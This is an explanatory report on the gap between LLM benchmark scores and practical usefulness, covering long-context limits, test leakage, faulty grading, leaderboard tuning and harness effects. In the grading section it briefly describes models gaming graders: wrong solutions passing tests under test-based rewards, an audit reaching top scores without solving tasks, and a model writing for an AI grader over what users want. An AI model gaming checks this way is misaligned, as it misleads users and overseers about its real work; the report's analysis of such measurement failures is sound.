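# The gap between benchmark scores and practical use of large language models, and how far it lies in handling long context

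## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do tools that write software. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, and those scores have climbed steeply. Many people who use the models at work report smaller gains than the scores suggest. They often complain that over a long document or a long job, the model stops accurately using information it already has. This complaint spread in 2025, and some of the relevant results are only weeks old, so the date of each result matters.

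### Tokens and context windows

The small pieces are called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text and with how the model splits it. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developer says it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes the window as a "working memory", distinct from the far larger body of text the model was trained on.

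The window must hold both the input and the reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The window's size can also depend on how a customer accesses the model. Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens for programmers but 500,000 in the chat product, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

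The table converts some familiar quantities into tokens. The figures for the two named novels come from *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a ratio of 1.33 tokens per word. The figure for the average novel comes from Google's *Long context*, which equates a million tokens with eight novels or 50,000 lines of code.

| Text | Tokens | Share of a one-million-token window |
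|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 64,000 | 6% |
| An average English novel | 125,000 | 13% |
| *War and Peace* | 753,000 | 75% |
| A codebase of one million lines | 20 to 33 million | 20 to 33 windows |

A codebase is all the source files behind a piece of software. A million lines is large, but some codebases in use are much larger. The last row gives a range because these conversions are rough, and elsewhere Google equates a million tokens with only 30,000 lines. On either figure, *War and Peace* fits easily, but the million-line codebase is far too large.

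### Benchmarks, agents and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problem reports from public software projects. A model passes a task if its change to the code makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Top scores rose from 40 percent to above 80 percent in one year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

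For such a task a model usually works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing another in a loop. The harness is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides what goes into the window. The plain harness that Belcak and colleagues used as their baseline adds every command and result to the end of one record and sends the model the whole record at each step. A long job therefore fills the window even if the original request was only a paragraph. When space runs short, a harness can replace the earlier part of the record with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. Since that is more than its window holds, the model must be working much of the time from summaries or notes, with the original text no longer in the window.

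*Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a benchmark score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Verma (2026) gives an extreme example in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, running one small model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of school mathematics problems and changing only the maximum length of the reply. The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of eight tokens, because the limit cut off every answer, and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. Verma then took one fixed set of replies and changed only the rule that picks out the final answer, and the score ranged from 55 to 90 percent. A benchmark score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

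### The two parts of the claim

The claim under examination has two parts, and Valentine (2025), in *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, voiced versions of both.

One part of the claim is that gains in benchmark scores overstate gains in general capability, meaning the ability to do varied and useful work, including work that no benchmark covers. This compares two rates of improvement, so it could be true even if models were getting better at everything. It is awkward to test because it requires a measure of usefulness that is not itself a benchmark.

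The other part of the claim is that some abilities, chiefly the accurate use of a large working context, have hardly improved. A benchmark can settle this if it has construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Either part could be true without the other. A model that handles a million tokens perfectly might still do worse in practice than its scores suggest if benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. A model might also handle long inputs poorly while its scores accurately reflect its other abilities. People tend to conflate the two parts because one would help to explain the other. Much real work draws on a large body of information, while many benchmark questions fit into a few hundred tokens, so a weakness with long inputs would limit models in practical use without affecting most of their scores. Better handling of context would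 close most of the gap if this weakness were the main cause, but not if the main cause were tidy tasks or leaked test questions.

### Four meanings of "plateau"

People who say an ability has "plateaued" may mean any of four things. The scores below are invented. Each series gives the best score by any model at half-year intervals, on a test scored out of 100.

| Meaning | Invented scores |
|---|---|
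| Flat trend | 42, 43, 42, 43, 43 |
| Saturated test | 61, 85, 95, 97, 97 |
| Slower progress than on other tests | 30, 35, 41, 46, 52 (comparison test: 30, 52, 70, 83, 91) |
| Permanent ceiling | 42, 58, 66, 68, 68, and no later model ever passes 68 |

From here on, "plateau" means a **flat trend**, with little or no gain on a fixed measure over a stated period while the measure still has room to rise. To establish a plateau, a researcher needs to use the same test under the same conditions throughout, with enough questions to detect a gain. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 43 has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. A real gain of ten points could therefore still produce the flat series in the table. The researcher also needs to check that scores have room to rise. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench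 Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Faults like these can stop scores from rising well before they reach 100.

**Saturation** means that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. This may be because the models have mastered the task. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60.

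The index behind that count captures only the first condition. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the estimated error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). The result approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. On a benchmark of 500 questions, top scores from 86 to 90 percent give an index of 0.84 under the study's default settings. Top scores from 40 to 44 percent give 0.93, which indicates more saturation even though the best model still misses more than half the questions. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when performance is low. So the figure of 29 is not a count of solved tests. It is not a count of flat trends either, because the index compares several models at one date and a trend needs several dates.

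**Slower progress** is a weaker claim than a flat trend and easier to support, but it needs a unit that is comparable across tests. Ten points on one test are not the same amount of progress as ten points on another. Time is a better unit. In the invented series, the lagging test reaches 52 after two years and the comparison test reached it after six months, so the lag is eighteen months. Even this assumes that the two tests were equally hard to begin with. The cleanest comparison is to give the same models the same questions twice, once with a short input and once with a long one.

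The claim that there is a **permanent ceiling** covers models that do not exist yet, so no series of scores can establish it. Scores that have reached a permanent ceiling look the same as scores that are about to rise again. The claim needs an argument about mechanism, such as a proof that a certain design cannot perform a certain computation, and that argument would cover only models of that design. A single later model that passes the supposed limit refutes the claim. This has happened often enough to warrant caution. Akhtar and colleagues note that stalled benchmarks can start to separate models again after a change of method, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer.

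People usually describe the trend in how well models handle long context as flat. Evidence of slower progress would support a weaker version of this part of the claim.

### Stated window and usable length

A context window limits how much input a model accepts. This report describes how well the model uses that input by its usable context length, which is the longest input at which accuracy on a stated task stays above a stated threshold. Verma calls the same quantity "effective context". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the value applies to a specific combination of model, configuration, workload and threshold. Saying that a model "has a usable length of 200,000 tokens" is therefore incomplete without the configuration, workload and threshold.

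An invented model with a stated window of one million tokens makes the point. The middle columns give its accuracy at four input lengths.

| Task | 8K | 64K | 256K | 1M | Usable length at 90% | Usable length at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one stated fact | 99 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 1M | 1M |
| Total up entries from the whole text | 96 | 91 | 78 | 55 | 64K | 256K |
| Follow a chain of changes to its end | 93 | 74 | 41 | 20 | 8K | 64K |

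The same model can have a usable length of 8,000 tokens or a million, depending on the row and column chosen. A company could advertise the top row and a critic could quote the bottom one, and both would be accurate. The figures are also less precise than they look. For the middle task, the table shows only that accuracy crosses 90 percent somewhere between 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, and Verma recommends reporting the crossing as a range like this.

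Real models show the same pattern. Verma gave Qwen3-8B three tasks at several text lengths, with 30 trials of each task at each length. The model reproduced four planted strings in every trial up to 28,000 tokens. When it had to find the most common words in the text, it succeeded in 29 trials at 2,000 tokens and 27 at 28,000. When it had to follow a value through six successive updates, it succeeded in all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens but only 9 at 16,000. With only 30 trials, 27 successes are compatible with a true accuracy of about 74 to 97 percent, so the small drop on the word task may be chance, but the drop on the update task is too large to be chance. Two larger models of the same family made no errors on the update task at any length tested.

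Scale does not remove the difference between tasks, however. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (both since superseded), on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models had roughly saturated recall tests, but on several tasks that involved tracking a changing state, such as which ball lies under which cup after many swaps, they often did no better than a naive baseline. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code and allowed about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, so the results apply only to models working without tools.

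Published tests may also stop far short of the stated window. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. To keep the comparison fair, they limited inputs to 128,000 words, under 2 percent of the largest window.

### Four demands on a model

"Using a large context" covers several kinds of work, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. For example, a law firm might give a model the complete file of a commercial dispute.

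The model may have to *find facts*, such as the date on which the supplier signed the second contract. The answer appears in one place, and the difficulty is picking it out from similar passages.

The model may have to *reason over everything*, for example to find which of 400 invoices conflict with the agreed prices. No single passage contains the answer, and missing one conflicting invoice makes it wrong.

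Over several days of drafting, the model has to *keep track* of which arguments the partner has struck out, which version of the chronology is current, and what remains to be done. Much of this information was never in the file, because the work itself produced it, and the record may outgrow the window. This demand is not fully separate from the first two. Belcak and colleagues point out that a harness can store a long input outside the window and let the model open it piece by piece, which turns a long reading task into a long working session. A model that reads a million tokens badly might still handle a million-token file well this way, so evaluating the model alone can lead to a different conclusion than evaluating it with its harness.

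The last term is *retaining what was learned*. When the next dispute arrives, a human assistant would remember how this partner likes a chronology laid out and which mistakes to avoid. A model starts the new session with an empty context window unless the harness supplies notes from the old one. Such notes are not continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without separate retraining. A bigger window alone does not provide continual learning either.

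## How a score can rise without the ability rising

If benchmark gains overstate gains in capability, something other than the tested ability must be raising the scores. The four main candidates are test answers leaking into the training data, faulty grading, developers tuning a model towards a test they know, and developers choosing which settings and runs to report. All four happen, though some can lower a score as well as raise it.

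### Leaked answers

The effect of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked. The model gets leaked questions right at a rate m, and the others at its true success rate p. Its expected score is

S = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's tasks without having seen them before (p = 0.60). If 30 percent of the tasks have leaked (c = 0.30) and the model gets 95 percent of those right (m = 0.95), it scores 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.705. Leakage has added c(m − p) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points.

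That bonus shrinks as models improve. With the same leak, a model with p = 0.30 gains 19.5 points and one with p = 0.90 gains only 1.5. A leak of constant size makes progress look slower than it is, since each ten-point rise in p adds only seven points to the score. Leakage creates false progress only if c or m grows from one model to the next. This can easily happen with a popular benchmark, because more and more web pages discuss its tasks.

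The formula assumes that leaked tasks are as hard as the rest. The bigger problem in practice is that outsiders cannot see the training data, so they do not know c and have to look for signs of leakage instead.

One sign that a model has trained on a test is that it can recite it. OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 received each problem's description, its tests and the original fix by a human programmer. GPT-5 then questioned another model over 15 turns, adapting to its replies, while a judge model rated how much task-specific detail the other model revealed. In the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

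All three models tested, each from a different company, recited some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task from little more than its identifier. These examples prove that the models had been exposed to those tasks. We can't calculate c from them, because OpenAI published examples but no count, and a model may also benefit from a page it cannot quote.

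Another sign of recall is output containing information that the task does not supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test. The best score by any model had risen by 6.0 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. So even if recall explains only some of the 31 solutions, its effect is large compared with the progress that people inferred from the benchmark.

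The most direct check for leakage is to write new questions after training has ended. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on it. The same model scored 39.0 percent on an internal version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, according to the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent on the original and 5.5 percent on the internal version. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Leakage may well have inflated the old scores, but it did not create the improvement from one model to the next, which was larger on the fresh flaws (33.5 points) than on the old ones (21.5 points).

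Some testers avoid the problem by keeping their questions secret. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports top scores only on unpublished puzzle sets, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. A commenter under Valentine's post mentioned that the search company Kagi also tests models on unpublished questions. In early 2025, Kagi's ranking looked much like the public ones. This is evidence that leakage did not decide which models ranked highest, although every public score could still have been too high without changing the order.

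### Faulty grading

Besides leakage, OpenAI also criticized the tests that decide whether a solution passes SWE-bench Verified. It took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent.

Most of the faults were of two types. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test, for example, loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so any solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

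On their own, such faults lower scores. The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, but that is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best score was 80.9 percent, so solving more of the sound problems could add only about three points. A model could also gain by knowing what the hidden tests checked for, which a leaked solution would reveal. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a problem if they had seen it in training, and concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

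OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of recitation there, none of them a complete fix. Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. By September, the coding table on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra had no SWE-bench score of any kind.

Grading can also be too lenient, and this does raise scores. Suppose a test wrongly fails a share r of correct solutions and wrongly passes a share f of incorrect ones. The expected score is then

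S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

With invented values of p = 0.60, r = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the score is 0.56. If a later model has the same p but its wrong solutions pass the tests more often, so that f = 0.30, the score rises ten points to 0.66 even though the model solves no more problems than before. Training can cause this when a developer rewards a model for passing automatic tests. A wrong solution that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so f can rise along with p.

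A 2026 audit of agent benchmarks achieved top scores without solving the tasks. This proves that the grading could be exploited, but not that any published score was obtained this way.

The risk is different when a second model does the grading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression.

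### Tuning towards a known test

A developer can fit a model to a test without seeing any of the answers. This can happen on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A visitor types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors can ask anything, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j).

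*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from January 2024 to April 2025 on two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say that unequal treatment of a Cohere model prompted the study. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, it tested 27 versions and Google tested 10.

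Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every rating contains some luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95 percent interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true rating. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 21-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of contests, but it is enough to move a model several places up a crowded table.

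Meta's 27 versions differed, so Meta may also have found a better model by choosing the one that scored highest. Users benefit only if they receive the version that was ranked, and Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee this.

The companies that enter the most models in the Arena also collect the most questions from its visitors, and they can train on those questions. To measure how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times with the same budget, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

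| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, which shows that a large gain on the leaderboard need not come with a gain elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test instead of something general. The result does not establish that, because one would not expect practice at answering visitors' questions to teach a model facts, and a person whose own questions resemble the Arena's would probably notice a real improvement.

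The leaderboard could hardly measure gains in work with long documents, because it limited questions to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. A company that tuned its models to rank higher had no incentive from the leaderboard to improve how they handled long inputs. This is one way scores could have risen quickly while that ability lagged.

In the comments under Valentine's post, a Google DeepMind employee denied that the company deliberately trains on test data and described several layers of defence against it. He did not work on that stage of training, but he had looked into it after an earlier allegation. He granted that some contamination was possible, because papers and blog posts quote test questions without marking them. He also said that the company optimises for prominent benchmarks and that some overfitting was likely, especially to Chatbot Arena, and not only at Google.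 His denial carries limited weight, since an employee has an obvious reason to deny cheating, but his admission is more credible because it went against his employer's interest. He thought that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness because companies optimise for them, but that tests of agents still predicted it. He wrote this in 2025, before OpenAI gave up on the best-known agent test.

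### The choice of settings and runs

The largest recent example of a score that depends on settings comes from ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number human testers needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it grows long. The table gives scores and total costs, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, at four of the six settings for reasoning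 effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

People usually quote 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but these figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 35.9 points, and the higher score also cost less.

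OpenAI had already explained in July why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

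The model and the games were the same under both harnesses, which differed only in what information carried over from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the games, but in the standard harness it lost more than a third of the available score because it no longer had what it had worked out on earlier moves.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate a model's improvement. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that the 7.8 came from the standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the change of harness. OpenAI's launch page also puts the two numbers side by side and explains the change in a footnote. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. That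 gain of about 55 points is much smaller than the advertised 92, but still very large for one release.

The launch page also states that each score is the highest achieved at any effort setting. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, which scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at all six settings. Under the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and the same rule would report only the 62.7.

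A company can also choose which benchmark to put first. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, published on the day of the model's release, Willison (2026) noted that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who saw only that index would have concluded that the new model was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, again with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. The benchmark is now saturated with the adapted setup, but the standard harness still separates the two Astra models, with the newer one 7.6 points ahead.

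How a person uses the model determines which figure better predicts its performance. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both retain reasoning and compact long records, so the higher figure is the better guide for people who use those products. A business that connects the model to its own software without those features should expect performance closer to the lower figure. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It defends the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and it argues that a truly general system ought to manage with only its own notes. That is a reasonable demand to make of a future system, but most people don't use current systems that way.

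Neither figure predicts much about performance in ordinary jobs. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks.

Other models' scores depend on the harness in a similar way. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness and 30.16 percent without one. Strands was testing its own product, but the difference is so large that it is hard to treat a low score under a minimal harness as a limit of the model.

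### When scores understate what is available

The same reasoning can also count against the sceptics, because most benchmarks report one model's accuracy on one run, while a user can try several models and ask more than once. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference this makes. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks covering code, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, then calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always sends a question to the model most likely to get it right.

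The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4 percent, and the ideal selector averaged 88.8. Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54 percent reduction in errors. They calculated the percentage reduction for each benchmark and averaged the results, so nearly solved benchmarks count as much as hard ones. On one set of C++ exercises, a rise from 95.1 to 99.3 percent counts as an 86 percent reduction. The average error rate fell from 17.6 to 11.2 percent, a reduction of 36 percent. The smallest reduction was 14 percent, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents and the hardest of the 16 benchmarks for the ideal selector.

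Fowler and colleagues' method has to correct for the same luck that inflates ratings on Chatbot Arena. If a researcher runs each model ten times and takes the best average for every question, some of the winners will just have been lucky. Fowler and colleagues estimate how fast this error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and use that estimate to subtract the error. On average, the correction lowers the selector's accuracy only slightly, from 89.4 to 88.8 percent.

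The study's headline result, an 82 percent reduction in errors, needs stronger assumptions. Every model answers every question ten times, and a free, infallible judge picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, so the figure is best read as an upper limit for these models. The answers alone cost about 55 times as much as those of the best single model. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company whose business is directing questions to the most suitable model, so it has an interest in a large figure.

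Some kinds of work have a nearly perfect way to check answers. A programmer can run the tests, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. OpenAI's launch page gives the example of SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts.

Extra attempts do not always help so much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9 percent on the first attempt and only 68.7 percent within four. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, it would have reached about 96 percent within four attempts. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks, which it failed repeatedly. Extra attempts help only with tasks that a model can solve some of the time.

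Letters, legal summaries and plans usually can't be checked automatically. A user who receives ten drafts has to read them all to find the best, which may take more time than the model saved. The extra capability that Fowler and colleagues measured is real, but for this kind of work the score from a single run is closer to what the user gets.

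## How test tasks differ from real work

A benchmark score covers only the tasks on the test, so it can be misleading even without leaked answers, faulty grading or selective reporting. Test tasks tend to be short, with instructions that contain everything the model needs to know and results that a program can check. In a job, much of the work may be finding out what the client wants, which files are current and when the result is good enough.

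Even SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, leaves most of this out. Epoch AI considers the setup realistic because a model sees the same code and problem description as a project maintainer would. But OpenAI points out that people wrote those descriptions and tests for each other, often during long exchanges, and that they do not always define a clean, isolated task. The model gets the written material without the discussion around it and can't ask questions, and no person reads its code.

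Designers have practical reasons for using test tasks that differ from real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks are meant to compare new models with older ones, not with people, and that designers often restrict them to tasks that are easy to grade.

### From a score to a job

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a coding test, and a manager concludes that it could do most of a programmer's job. That conclusion needs four premises:

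1. The score reflects how well the model does the tasks on the test.
2. Those tasks are a fair sample of their kind, such as fixing bugs.
3. A model that is good at this kind of task also has the other abilities the job requires.
4. The job consists of separate tasks like these, so that doing each of them well amounts to doing the job.

Exams for people rarely need to test the basic abilities a job depends on. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor does. It doesn't test whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation or will ask for help when unsure, because almost every adult can do these things. Mental abilities also tend to go together in people, so someone who does well on one demanding test will probably do well on others.

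A computer program may have only the ability being tested. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but be unable to book a train ticket. The same task can also differ in difficulty for people and models. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) gives the example of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. Language models scored about the same on the easier and hardest questions, so what made the hardest ones hard for people made little difference to the models.

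There is some evidence that abilities are correlated in models too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as two tests of the same capability. A high rank on one capability test therefore predicts a high rank on another.

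This only partly supports the manager's inference. The largest open model in the study had more than a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. Over such a range, the large models will beat the small ones at nearly everything, and that alone is enough to make the rankings agree. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one exchange, to save computing. We can't tell from agreement among short tests whether any of them predicts how a model will do over a week of work.

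### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

The agreement between rankings is also a problem for construct validity. If a reasoning test and a knowledge test rank models in the same order, it is hard to argue that either measures the specific ability in its name. For example, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so it may mostly measure reasoning.

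For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 percent used only artificial ones. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

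A convenient choice of questions can distort a benchmark result. Some benchmarks reuse AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers of a real calculation.

The review's main weakness is that it measures what designers documented, and a test can be valid even if its designer never defended it in print. The review also gives every paper equal weight, although a few benchmarks account for most of the scores that companies advertise, and it excludes tests that companies released without a conference paper. Most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

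Fodor concludes that benchmark performance is not a reliable indicator of general cognitive ability, partly because developers optimize for the tests and test designers seldom check whether high scores predict practical success. Fodor compares this with coaching for IQ tests, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. Developers can fit a model to a test much more thoroughly than a teacher can coach a person.

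Fodor cites experiments in which researchers altered questions in ways that should not matter. In one, changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by 1 to 9 points, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered it by up to 65 points. Fodor concludes that models learn superficial patterns rather than the structure of the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from models such as BERT and GPT-4, which were already old when Fodor wrote in February 2025. Fodor acknowledged that reasoning models were too new to evaluate properly, but still expected them to have the same weakness. One of the cited results was already evidence against this, since the early reasoning model o1-preview lost only 17 points to the irrelevant remark. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which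 had no published solutions it could have memorized.

Fodor's two lines of argument are also in tension. The altered arithmetic problems are themselves a benchmark, and nobody has shown that a drop in scores on them predicts failure at work. If benchmark scores are weak evidence about practical ability, that applies to low scores as well as high ones. This criticism is therefore a reason to measure practical work directly, but it doesn't establish how well models do that work.

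### Would the project accept the code?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five models to 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They did not know which solutions came from a model, and they judged each as they would a real contribution, although they could not run the project's usual automatic checks.

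The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so a rejection may reflect a reviewer's taste as well as a real fault. METR adjusts for this by dividing every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

A solution has to pass the tests and then satisfy a maintainer, so the two rates multiply. If a share s of solutions pass, and maintainers accept a share a of those, the share accepted overall is

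A = s × a

With invented values of s = 0.60 and a = 0.40, the model scores 60 percent on the benchmark, but maintainers accept 24 percent of its solutions. Dividing that 24 percent by 0.68 gives 35 percent.

METR found that the benchmark score exceeded the acceptance rate by 34.9 points on average, or by 24.2 points after the adjustment. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them:

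s − A = 0.349 and s − A/0.68 = 0.242

Maintainers accepted about 39 percent of the solutions that passed the tests, which is about 58 percent of their acceptance rate for human work. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions, even after adjusting for the human acceptance rate.

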